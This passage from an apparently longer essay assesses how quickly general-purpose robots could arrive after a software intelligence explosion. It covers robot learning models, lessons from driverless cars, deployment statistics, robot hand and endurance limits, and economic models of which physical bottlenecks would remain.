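Robots also need less data to learn a skill than they used to. According to Generalist, earlier general-purpose models needed enormous sets of teleoperated examples to succeed more than 90% of the time, while GEN-1 needed an hour of data per task. GEN-1.5 can attempt a task without further training after a person demonstrates it once with handheld grippers. But its memory holds only the last 30 seconds, including the demonstration, so this method suits tasks that last seconds. Skills learned this way are also more fragile than those learned through training.

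Robot models may also be starting to improve predictably with scale, as language models did. Generalist trained GEN-1.5 for more than eight months, and it got steadily better at predicting the next movement in recordings held back from training. The company says it cannot yet see where the improvement will level off. It is less clear how much lower prediction error helps a robot finish chores. A model might get better at predicting ordinary movements but still fail at the rare, awkward moment that ruins the task.

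For now, developers usually have to adapt a robot model to each job. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops such models, named working in new homes as the biggest challenge in robotics. Eighteen months later it opened its latest models to outside developers. Under the arrangement described in the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), developers upload data from their own robots, train the model further on it, and run the result over the internet. This takes much less data and effort than building a model from scratch.

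### Costly trial and error

A coding agent can try a thousand versions of a program and discard the ones that fail, but a robot that fails may damage the goods, the room or itself. Sangbae Kim, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Quanta Magazine that people tried long ago to teach robots to walk by reinforcement learning. With conventional motors, the robot broke when an attempt failed. Kim's group pioneered springier electric motors that survive knocks, and simulation let most of the failures happen on a computer instead.

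Figure trained the part of its Helix 02 model that controls balance and movement entirely in simulation, running more than 200,000 practice environments at once, according to *Introducing Helix 02*. Even if each ran no faster than real life, one hour of training would contain about 23 years of practice. This largely removed the need for trial and error on real robots for walking and running. Simulated practice has helped less with handling objects, for the reasons Goldberg gives, though GEN-1.5 is one promising exception. After Generalist gave the model demonstrations recorded in a simulator, a real robot could carry out some of the tasks, even though the model had never trained on simulated data.

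Driverless cars are the most complete precedent for a robot that has to learn in public. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, first attended a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks writes that people began to think such cars might be practical in 2007, when the US military's research agency held a race for them through mock city streets. In 2012 he rode safely onto a Californian highway and back in a Google prototype. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began charging passengers around Phoenix in December 2018, at first with a safety driver in the car, and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020.

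By mid-2026 Waymo was licensed to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. It served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten by the end of 2026. Paid rides began 31 years after the motorway demonstration, and after 39 years the leading American fleet was still tiny compared with the number of cars in a single city.

People still support the cars, too. Brooks describes three groups at Waymo: customer agents, staff who can send a car instructions such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers left open. In May 2026, after several safety incidents, Waymo stopped its cars from using freeways. The technology had first impressed people on a motorway in 1987, because steady driving in one direction is easy to demonstrate. The difficult part was handling the many rare events, which engineers discovered by driving millions of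 miles.

How far this history applies to other robots depends partly on the starting date. For most of the first 25 years, computers could not reliably recognise a pedestrian, and more road testing would not have fixed that. The first paid service came only six years after the 2012 ride. General-purpose robots in 2026 have vision and language models that the early driverless cars lacked, so the six-year interval may be the better guide.

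Mistakes also do more harm in some jobs than in others. A car that makes one serious error in a million miles can kill someone, while a robot that drops one towel in fifty is only annoying. Companies can therefore put towel-folding robots to work when they are much less reliable than a car must be, and collect data from them sooner. But a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake without hitting anything, while a household robot has to touch almost everything, including hot pans and, if it cares for the elderly, frail people. Brooks knows of no robot that can repeatedly and dependably help a person out of bed, wash them or take them to the toilet.

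### Copying a model and building a robot

A better robot model can spread to suitable existing robots as quickly as a better language model spreads to existing computers, but each additional robot takes time to build. Robots also face a delay that Brooks describes for software, which he says usually takes about 20 years to spread widely because businesses are slow to reorganise around it. For example, Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012.

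The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and that the number in use rose 9% to 5 million (*Press Releases*, 2026). That is an increase of roughly 400,000, so about a third of the new robots must have replaced old ones. At 9% a year, the number in use would double in about eight years. Manufacturers worldwide have one robot for every 66 employees. South Korea has the highest ratio, with about one for every nine.

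Businesses in the United States installed 38,000 industrial robots in 2025, an 11% rise. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) attributes the recovery mainly to food producers and industries outside manufacturing. Carmakers remained the largest buyers, with 13,500.

Few of these machines resemble the robots in forecasts of an industrial explosion. Most repeat the same movements, for example to weld car bodies, in workspaces that engineers have arranged around them. Professional service robots work outside factory production, in places such as warehouses, hospitals and hotels. Their sales grew faster, by 24% to almost 250,000, of which transport and logistics accounted for 117,000.

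Humanoids are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, equal to around 2% of that year's industrial robot installations. Some were already cheap. Unitree launched its small R1 in July 2025 at about $5,900, and the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo that October at $20,000. A full-time worker in a rich country costs more than either robot in a year, so either would quickly pay for itself if it could do the same job. The low sales suggest that buyers doubt the robots can do the work.

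One of the companies Brooks founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into people's homes. Factories can evidently make robots in very large numbers when the robots are useful and sell at a price people will pay, though a robot vacuum is far easier to make than a humanoid with working hands.

### Paid work, trials and demonstrations

News reports tend to describe paid robot work, company trials and staged videos in the same tone. By 2026 robots did a great deal of paid work, but nearly all of it was narrow, such as welding, sorting parcels, moving warehouse shelves and driving passengers. General-purpose robots did very little paid work.

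According to *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, Robot.com had put nearly 40 of its R-noid robots into commercial use with about a dozen customers by June 2026. The San Francisco company is known for small robots that deliver food on university campuses. The R-noid has a humanoid upper body on wheels. At a golf course in New York, one R-noid loads food into delivery robots and helps the staff pack orders. Robot.com presents it as a machine for repetitive commercial tasks rather than a universal assistant, and for now the company's pitch to customers is more about happier employees than lower wage bills.

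Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit is about to begin a trial with the US Air Force. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Robotics & physical AI* listed an 18-month contract to test Digit in aircraft inspections at a base in Georgia. Because the contract is for a test, it is weak evidence that Digit can do the job.

Investors are paying for work they expect robots to do in the future. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, though it had no revenue yet (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). The company conceded that real-world uses of robots "are not easy".

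Demonstration videos are the least reliable evidence. Newman points out that a company may show the one success in a hundred attempts, arrange the room to avoid anything the robot does badly, or edit the video so that the robot seems faster and steadier than it is. Frequent camera cuts are a warning sign. Generalist's long uncut runs and Figure's success rates are more informative than most because they indicate how often the robot fails. Public competitions are better evidence, since the competitors do not choose the tasks and the audience sees the failures.

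### The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games

The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing allow a rough year-on-year comparison. More than 500 humanoids competed at the first Games, in August 2025, and many toppled, crashed or collapsed and needed human help, according to AP's *Photos of Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games* (2025). In August 2026, 666 teams brought 2,056 robots.

The robots' winning time over 100 metres fell from more than 20 seconds to 8.64 seconds. Over 1,500 metres it fell from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 2 minutes 22 seconds, more than a minute faster than the human record, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). But the robots had trouble stopping, and several sprinters, including the champion, ran into a padded barrier after the finish. Sparks flew, and staff put out the machines with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of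 them away on stretchers.

The organisers also added 21 contests based on real jobs. In the household event, robots tidied a living room, folded clothes, and washed and hung up laundry for up to 300 points. Partway through, a voice told the robot to stop, bring in a parcel and then resume its chores. Tao (2026) reports in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* that judges deducted points for collisions and dropped items, and halved a robot's score if a person took control at any point. Hotel robots had 30 minutes to deliver luggage, restock a room and make the bed. In the restaurant contest, robots had to set a microwave timer for five minutes and lost points if they were off by more than a minute.

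The tolerances suggest the organisers thought robots could not yet match hotel staff, since a hotel would not employ a cleaner who needed half an hour for one room and sometimes lost control of the luggage trolley. The official summary of the Games reports that many robots could arrange nameplates, print documents and shred paper on their own, and describes a contest to charge three cars in half an hour. It includes winning times for the races but no completion rates for the jobs, so the Games measured progress in running far more precisely than in work.

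*Robot events in China highlight accelerating embodied intelligence innovation through industrial application* (闫, 2026) reports that robotics entrepreneurs at the event also stressed the need to turn athletic ability into productive work, because robots that only perform are unlikely to win orders. Hurst, whose company makes Digit, told AP that the real measure would be humanoids working autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories and justifying their cost. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks it will be a very long time before humanoids help people with everyday tasks at home.

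### Who expects general-purpose robots soon

Wang expects a breakthrough in two to three years at the earliest and in five to ten at the latest, which means between 2028 and 2036, counting from August 2026. Wang defines a breakthrough as a robot completing about 80% of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place after simple spoken or written instructions, which makes the forecast easier to check than most. The nearest published result is Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes, but it covers three kinds of chore, and many of the remaining tasks are harder.

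Some of the optimists' best evidence is that robots have progressed faster than some experts expected. Roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household challenges as an alternative to robot sports, including opening doors, buttoning shirts and using keys, and expected them to take years. Within three months, a Physical Intelligence robot had done 11 of them, including washing a window and spreading peanut butter, according to a news-site summary, Briefly's *Why humanoid robots are learning everyday tasks faster than expected*. Doing each task once does not show that a robot can do it every day in any house, but Holson had chosen the tasks because they looked out of reach.

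Generalist compares its progress with the development of language models. GPT-2 showed that one model could learn many tasks but had little commercial use, and GPT-3 was good enough for some paid work, such as writing advertisements. Generalist places GEN-1 at about the GPT-3 stage. ChatGPT came about two and a half years after GPT-3. If robot models advance at the same pace, their equivalent of ChatGPT would arrive around the end of 2028, close to Wang's earliest date. But OpenAI could use text that people had already written, whereas Generalist has to record every hour of training data itself.

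Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, also favours collecting a lot of data and training large models, and considers today's robots bad but built on good foundations. Other roboticists think the whole approach is mistaken. Frank Park, who wrote a standard textbook on robotics, told Quanta Magazine that vision-language-action models are "doomed to fail" because they do not learn the physics of force and acceleration at a basic level. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, has been surprised by how far these models can go without a sense of touch, but even she thinks an internet-sized dataset of positions would probably not be enough by itself.

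Brooks is the most prominent sceptic about timing and has published dated predictions since 2018. In mid-2026 he wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps, and that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure published results from 30 unfamiliar homes that September, which address part of his objection, but the task was tidying a living room, which does not require climbing stairs. Both sides have a commercial interest. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for some of the same jobs, while Wang, Figure and Generalist have robots or robot models to sell.

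The two sides are closer on dates than their tone suggests. Brooks expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, which overlaps with the later part of Wang's range. They differ more about what follows. Wang forecasts when the first robot will be able to do most everyday tasks, while Brooks thinks getting millions of people to use a working product is far harder than making it work. If deployment took as long as it has for driverless cars, a robot that met Wang's standard in 2029 would still be operating in fleets of thousands in the late 2030s.

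## Whether superhuman software would solve robotics

A software intelligence explosion could shorten these timetables by producing AI that is better at controlling robots or at doing robotics research. How much either would help depends on what limits today's robots. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* asked whether robots have bad bodies or bad brains, and leaned towards bad brains, as with driverless cars.

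### The piloting argument

The reader who made the piloting argument under the Inference Magazine essay objected to its picture of AI as a researcher that invents better algorithms for robots. The reader argued that if AI can operate robots directly, all of robotics becomes no harder than teleoperation, which people learn within hours.

An earlier online discussion, *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, contains a more careful version, in which a cheap AI can operate a robot exactly as well as a typical person with the same sensors and the same hours of practice. One contributor expected such robots to become hugely profitable immediately, with billions in use within a few years. Others replied that affordable robots are slow and fragile, and that people are still cheaper for many jobs. But another contributor pointed out that part of the hardware cost comes from poor software,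 because a badly controlled robot needs better sensors, special grippers and carefully arranged surroundings to make up for its mistakes. With good enough software, a cheaper robot could do the same work.

The ability of people to pilot robots is not enough to show that an AI could do it too. A human pilot has spent decades seeing, reaching and judging weights, with a brain that evolved to do so. A few hours of practice only teach the pilot how the controls correspond to familiar movements. An AI that became superhuman by improving AI software would not automatically have that background.

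*The AI industrial explosion part 5*, from a series of posts about a fully automated economy, defends the step from software to robotics without assuming superintelligence. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all the work people do remotely. This work requires real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning, and a system with these skills should be able to learn to operate most machines. Large models are currently too slow to control a grip from moment to moment, but developers already pair them with smaller, faster models that handle the movement.

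This defence is convincing for an AI that can do every remote job. But a software explosion might begin with systems that are good at AI research and much weaker at other things, and those systems would still have to learn physical work.

### Learning physical work from recordings

Davidson's 2026 Forethought essay on data bottlenecks explains how AI systems might learn jobs outside AI research. During an intelligence explosion, AI companies would train their systems mainly for AI research and related fields such as mathematics and software engineering. The trained networks would know little about the details of most other jobs, and Davidson does not expect them to do those jobs straight away. But the research would have produced a learning algorithm that needs far less data, and learning algorithms carry over between fields much better than trained networks do.

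A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, a learning algorithm from Google DeepMind, mastered both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text and later found that it also worked for images, audio and robot control. Davidson also cites human learning, which evolved for hunting on the savannah and turned out to work for string theory. That example gives weaker support than it seems to, because people went from physical skills to abstract ones. AI would have to go the other way, which is closer to the Transformer's move from text to robot control.

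AI companies could also deliberately look for learning methods that transfer from digital to physical tasks. They could develop a method on some digital tasks, try it on very different ones, such as a video game or specialised accounting software, and check it on a few physical tasks. Davidson expects the resulting method to need no more real-world data than a person does, though he is unsure whether training a network from scratch will ever be that efficient. Alternatives include models that learn on the job from their working memory, models that generate their own practice material, and new kinds of learning system.

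The real-world data could then come from workers. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 600,000 hours per job, roughly as much as Generalist used to train GEN-1 on all its activities. Skills specific to one person's role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow that person. Some firms would refuse to share what makes them competitive, but might accept a model trained only for their own use. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

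The guess is about how soon AI would know how to do the work, not whether suitable robots would exist. It also relies on recordings that show little of the force a worker applies. Human apprentices can learn from watching partly because they then practise with hands they have used all their lives. An AI would also need some practice with each type of robot, though it might need only hours if it learned as quickly as a human pilot.

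Other robot systems besides GEN-1.5 can attempt a task after one demonstration. In Koetsier's *Teaching robots like humans*, Edward Johns of Imperial College London discusses a robot that learned 1,000 tasks in 24 hours. His team used a single demonstration of each task, trained partly in simulation, and treated reaching for an object and interacting with it as separate phases. The startup Skild AI says its S1 model can learn tasks lasting up to ten minutes from one video, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026). But a robot that learns a task quickly may not be able to adapt when the task changes. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, gave the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given one with buckles.

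### What human pilots can do with today's robots

Teleoperation can test a robot's body separately from its software. If a skilled pilot can do a job by controlling the robot remotely, the body is good enough and only the software is missing. If the pilot fails, there is little reason to expect software of human ability to do the job with that robot. But a failure is less informative than a success, because the pilot may be struggling with the controls or a poor view of the work. An AI connected directly to the robot's cameras and motors could avoid some of these problems.

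People have long done skilled work by remote control. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that they have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery. Newer machines can do a wide range of light household work. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids served drinks, apparently with human operators in control. A pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset has used 1X's Neo to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry, and an earlier Neo cooked a steak dinner in the same way.

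Physical Intelligence's attempt at Holson's household challenges allows a more direct comparison. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, the company's staff teleoperated it through the task 176 times, producing about eight hours of data, so the hardware was evidently capable of the job. Working by itself on the challenges, the robot succeeded only 52% of the time, so better software could have roughly doubled its success rate on the same hardware.

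The same figures show that this kind of work is slow. Eight hours for 176 socks is nearly three minutes each, while a person can turn a sock inside out in seconds. The autonomous robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the challenges. Some of the delay comes from the controls or from cautious software, but the figures do not measure how much of it would remain with a perfect pilot.

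Pilots have demonstrated far fewer heavy tasks with general-purpose robots. *Part 5* found few examples of these robots using tools or applying much force, and none of humanoids digging or using power tools. It attributes this mainly to what developers have chosen to build, since a household robot has to be safe rather than strong. Industrial arms can already lift up to 2,300 kilograms, so machines can be strong enough, but this doesn't show that one machine can combine such strength with a plumber's mobility and delicate touch.

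Companies do not hire remote pilots in low-wage countries to do ordinary jobs through robots, but this is only weak evidence that existing robot bodies are inadequate. Binder explains that remote control has been worthwhile only where a person could not be present. The company has to pay for the robot as well as the pilot, and the pilot is slower than a worker on the spot. If the work takes four times as long, remote control saves money only when the pilot earns less than a quarter of the local wage, even before counting the cost of the robot. A cheap AI pilot would remove most of the wage bill.

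### Strength, touch and endurance

Even with perfect control, a robot would be limited by what its hands can lift and feel. The Inference Magazine essay quotes figures from Construction Physics comparing human and robot hands. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which its maker advertises as the most advanced five-fingered robot hand, could carry only 4. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand in the comparison had 17 touch sensors and another, from Unitree, had 94.

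The best robot hands have since improved. In September 2026 Newman wrote that some have as many as 27 degrees of freedom (separate ways their joints can move), compared with roughly two dozen in a human hand. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single robot fingertip. But these counts make robot hands look closer to human ones than they are in daily use, because no company has made such tiny sensors durable enough for heavy use, and no hand matches the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Newman links to one assessment that the newest hands are roughly equal to human ones in dexterity and sensing, but not in strength, robustness or ease of manufacture.

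Roboticists disagree about how much touch matters. Brooks notes that manipulating objects was very hard for Heinrich Ernst's robot in 1961, and argues that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity because their developers do not try to reproduce the human sense of touch. It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* disagrees with that conclusion but takes the problem of missing data seriously. If robots lack good touch sensors, their recordings lack touch data, and a better learning algorithm cannot recover all of that data from video.

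Cameras may replace some of this information. Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are far worse than cameras, and more expensive and delicate. Physical Intelligence and Sunday Robotics therefore put a camera on the robot's wrist, where it can see the rubber on the fingers bend as they squeeze something. *Part 5* adds that people with anaesthetised fingertips become clumsy but can still lift a full glass without spilling it. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with almost no sense of touch. These examples are good evidence that a capable mind can do a lot with a crude hand. They are weaker evidence about work done out of sight, such as attaching a connector behind a panel, where touch has to replace vision.

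The robot's endurance also limits what a pilot can do. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system that makes a humanoid copy a human operator's whole-body movements. The robot's motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, especially when it crouched. Unitree's G1, a popular research humanoid, once managed about five minutes of carrying a light box before it needed to cool for half an hour or more. According to an analyst quoted by Understanding AI, operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. Unitree builds cheap robots, so better components might reduce the overheating.

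A robot that needs these rests could still pay for itself within months. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it had to rest as often as a G1, payback would take 10 to 18 weeks. If it also worked at a quarter of human speed, payback would take about 9 to 16 months. The robot could still be a good investment, but it would have to last that long without expensive repairs.

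Batteries also cause idle time, and the consultancy McKinsey considers them the main obstacle to humanoids working full shifts. Its *Humanoid robots* suggests battery packs that people or machines can swap within minutes, or fast charging during planned breaks. Neither requires a better battery, though a workplace would need spare packs or chargers.

### Which obstacles software could remove

Newman's list of obstacles to general-purpose robots includes problems of hardware, control and judgement. The table shows what better software could plausibly do about the main obstacles and what problems would remain.

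| Obstacle | What software could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a hand | Find a good grip, plan how to fold a shirt, react when soft material shifts | The need to detect slips and forces quickly |
| Building a hand | Suggest designs and materials | Making it strong, sensitive and durable at the same time |
| Understanding a cluttered scene | Identify objects, safe footholds and places to grasp | Objects the cameras cannot see |
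| Planning and reacting | Order the steps of a repair and change the plan when a bolt sticks | Very little |
| Understanding the assignment | Use common sense and ask sensible questions | Learning facts about a particular home, workplace or patient |
| Strength, endurance and power for electronics | Choose efficient movements and use less computation | Limits of motors, cooling and batteries |
| Falling over | Improve balance and recovery | A legged robot can collapse if its motors stop |

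Software could therefore remove most of the obstacles that make robots look unintelligent, including their difficulty with long jobs. According to Understanding AI, Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember at most 15 minutes of its own actions, by compressing its observations into text. Current robots are also too unreliable to string together tens or hundreds of different steps. A superhuman planner with a larger memory could keep track of an engine repair that takes all day, and existing machines might already be able to make each movement the repair requires.

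Some of the remaining hardware problems involve trade-offs. Wheels let a robot carry more weight, including larger batteries, and make it less likely to fall. But a wheeled robot cannot climb stairs or step over clutter, and it has trouble leaning into a cupboard. Agility Robotics describes a similar conflict in the design of arms, which should swing freely to help a walking robot balance but also apply large forces to lift heavy things. Better control can improve how a robot performs within such a trade-off, but removing the trade-off requires a different body.

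### Designing better bodies

AI could help to design those bodies, though the Inference Magazine essay argues that it probably could not do so from start to finish without slow physical work. The essay's examples come from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, which supports three projects on touch. One is making an electronic skin from strain and temperature sensors and a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it. Another locates pressure from changes in voltage across a continuous conducting surface, and the third uses changes in magnetic fields.

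Other ARIA projects aim to replace or simplify the motors. Electric motors produce little turning force for their size, react slowly and work badly when shrunk to fit a finger. One group is stacking layers of material with liquid droplets and electrodes between them, so that an electric current makes the stack squeeze. Another is developing a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle but currently needs a very high voltage. Three more projects would reduce the number of gearboxes, for example by using magnets to control rotation or clutches to share one gearbox among several joints.

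A superhuman AI could suggest materials, arrange touch sensors so that the wiring fits, and weigh strength against cost. It would still need experimental data on how new materials behave. It would also have to find out whether a sensor keeps working after a month of hard use, which a simulation can predict only if it includes the right kinds of damage.

A fault in Agility's robots illustrates the difficulty. After some of its humanoids had worked for a while, one leg would fail when the robot crouched and recover when it stood up. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing, until eventually crouching would disconnect a cable and straightening the leg would push it back in. A simulation would have revealed this only if somebody had thought to model a flexing circuit board and a loose cable. A physical test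 might have revealed it without anyone suspecting the cause, and a machine could repeat the movement day and night.

Simulation can still save a lot of time by reducing the number of prototypes. Suppose each version of a robot hand takes three months to design, two to build and one to test for wear, and engineers need five versions. The project takes 30 months. If AI makes design almost instant, it takes about 15. If better simulation also cuts the number of versions to two, it takes about six, nearly all of it spent on building and testing. AI could shorten the project further by building several versions at once or speeding up the workshop.

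Research on robot software faces a milder version of the same problem. The Inference Magazine essay points out that a company can test a better AI researcher entirely on computers, but eventually has to test a better robot algorithm in the real world. Realistic enough simulations would reduce the number of real-world trials. The essay mentions Genie 2, a Google DeepMind model that could turn an image into a consistent three-dimensional world for up to a minute. Such models seem more promising for planning and coarse movements than for fine finger control. However, a reader of *Part 5* argues that building a good simulator mainly takes programming and physics, so AI could make major progress on simulators well before it can do every human job.

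AI can also run the physical trials itself. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, software from NVIDIA researchers that runs autonomous experiments on real robots, like those AI agents already run on computers. Clark calls it a crude self-improvement loop. With such a system, people don't have to set up each trial, and more robots can run more trials at once. But the robots still need time to make each movement, and broken parts still need replacing.

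According to Quanta Magazine, legged robots owe much of their present agility to smaller electric motors, which began to replace heavy hydraulics in 2016. The version of Atlas, a Boston Dynamics humanoid, that competed in 2015 moved haltingly, while the current one can breakdance. The new motors, faster perception and, later, language models all contributed to this improvement. Since software alone did not produce it, it is risky to assume that software alone will produce the next one.

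Estimates of how long better robot bodies would take are mostly guesses. An earlier article in Newman's newsletter claimed that once AI could do most knowledge work, highly capable robots would follow within a few years at most. A reply on Second Thoughts to a request for justification cited recent progress in robotics, help from AI with further research, and the enormous investment that would follow once success looked close, but admitted that all of this was "handwaving". *Part 5* also expects little extra delay, because it considers the remaining work to be engineering rather than new science. That is a fair description of a stronger arm or a better-cooled motor, but it fits ARIA's artificial muscles and electronic skins less well because they depend on new materials.

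### How much work needs good hands

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as solving robotics. The Inference Magazine essay considers whether robots could do every human task and concludes that they could not with today's hardware. Binder and *Part 5* consider whether machines could take over industrial production, which requires much less because robots could run a steel mill without being able to look after a baby.

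*Part 5* estimates how much less by examining the occupations needed in an economy devoted mainly to building machines. It divides them into tasks using O\*NET, a US database of what people do at work, and weights each task by the number of people who do it. More than half of the work either is unnecessary in such an economy or can be done remotely. Another 6% consists of operating machines such as cranes, and 8% of inspecting things or reading instruments. Only 33% requires a machine that can move around and handle objects.

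About half of that manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction, and 18% is maintenance and repair, which makes up about 6% of all the labour. Repair is the hardest to automate because every breakdown is different and the faulty part is often difficult to reach. The post includes a guess that today's machines could not do a few per cent of tasks even with AGI in control. These figures depend on the post's classification of the tasks, and the post says that the construction tasks were not checked one by one.

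Companies could also change the work to suit the machines. A robot does not need fingers to use a drill if engineers attach the drill directly to its arm. Builders can assemble and test a whole power room in a factory and deliver it as a unit, and maintenance crews can replace a faulty module and repair it later on a bench. New equipment could have self-aligning connectors and cable routes that a machine can reach. Wiring is an example of the work that is left. Machines can already cut, strip and join wires, but people still route almost all the cable bundles that go into vehicles and other products, because the cables are floppy and nearly every design is different.

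Redesign helps least with the buildings and machines that already exist. Their designers put bolts and connectors where a human hand could reach them, sometimes only by feel. Owners could scrap some of this equipment early, but it may be cheaper to keep employing people to work on the rest until robots have a better sense of touch.

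## What would be scarce after a software intelligence explosion

If a software intelligence explosion made thinking abundant, progress would next depend on things that thinking alone cannot supply. These might include robots, chips, electricity, laboratory experiments and permission to build.

### Why cheap thinking runs into a limit

Suppose a house takes 100 hours of planning and 100 hours of construction. If AI does all the planning, people can spend all their time on construction and build twice as many houses. After that, making the AI a thousand times better at planning does not increase the number of houses built. Planning and construction are complements, like compute and research labour in the more pessimistic models of AI research.

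In reality, better planning would also save some construction work, so the limit is less strict. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) model this with the formula Davidson used for compute and research labour, but their two inputs are cognitive work (anything people can do remotely) and physical work. They set the elasticity of substitution at 0.6. The table shows the results if the two kinds of work have equal weights and everything starts at 1.

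| Cognitive work | Output with the original physical capacity | Output with twice the physical capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.8 | 5.7 |

Unlimited intelligence therefore raises output less than threefold. It also makes physical capacity much more valuable, because doubling that capacity then doubles output, whereas at the start it adds about 36%.

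The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu took their figure from estimates for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a more pessimistic illustration by Charles Jones, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. In Kording and Marinescu's formula, with equal weights, a limit of 19% corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2. If the elasticity is 1 or more, there is no limit.

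*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats every task in the economy as a weak link, so the scarcest task limits total output even if all the others are free. In its simulations, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, which happens around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts much earlier automation than Jones does, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

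A reader of *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, a shorter essay by Kording and Marinescu, objected that AI could design robots and the processes for making them. This is consistent with the formula, in which the limit on output rises in proportion to physical capacity, so the effect depends on how fast that capacity can grow. Capital input in the United States grew 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that doubles it about every 21 years.

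Even if physical capacity is the limit, the shortage could be of computer chips rather than robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), which uses a similar model, counts both as physical capital.

### Five candidates

| Candidate | What sets its pace | What robots would change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Research and testing, then printing in existing factories, then building new ones | Little in design, a great deal in construction and mining |
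| Energy | Building power stations and grids; eventually, the supply of sunlight | Faster construction |
| Laboratory experiments | Skilled handling, and the time that materials, animals and patients take to respond | More experiments at once, but the same waiting time |
| Physical labour | The number of workers, their skill and their equipment | Robots would replace the workers |
| Permission | Laws, official schedules and public consent | Almost nothing |

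Robots would help with four of the five, which is a good reason to expect strong demand for them. But AI progress depends most directly on chips, which could improve a lot before robots are common.

### Better chips from existing factories

The chip-technology loop requires AI to take over chip research and design, but people can keep doing the physical work in the factories. Better chips can run more AI researchers and train more capable ones, which then design the next chips.

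Better chip designs could add a lot of computing power without new factories. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes a year to print as many AI chips as already exist. At that rate, a year of printing the old design would double the world's AI computing power. If the same factories could switch at once to a chip ten times as good, a year of printing would bring the total to 11 times its starting level.

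The switch would take time. Improvements to ASML's printing machines, for example, have to wait until someone builds and installs the new equipment. Advances in materials can take much longer to reach a factory. Chip researchers also need physical experiments, so a shortage of laboratory capacity could slow this loop even if it never slowed the software loop.

In the past, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of computation per dollar. Doubling research labour alone would achieve less, and returns should fall as chips approach physical limits, but Davidson and colleagues still expect it to produce more than one doubling. They give the chip-technology loop about a 65% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, compared with about 50% for software. The chance is about 75% for the two together and 90% if robots also take over chip production.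 They exclude the effects of regulation and conflict from these estimates.

### How far the loops could run

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how much each loop could increase effective compute (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) before it reached physical limits.

| Loop | Possible increase | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10^12 | A factor of 10^5 to match the efficiency of human learning, then 10^7 beyond it |
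| Chip technology | About 10^6 | A factor of 100 with the current kind of chip, and the rest from approaching Landauer's limit, a minimum energy cost for ordinary computation |
| Chip production | About 10^5 | The energy available on Earth; capturing all the sun's output would add a factor of 10^9 |

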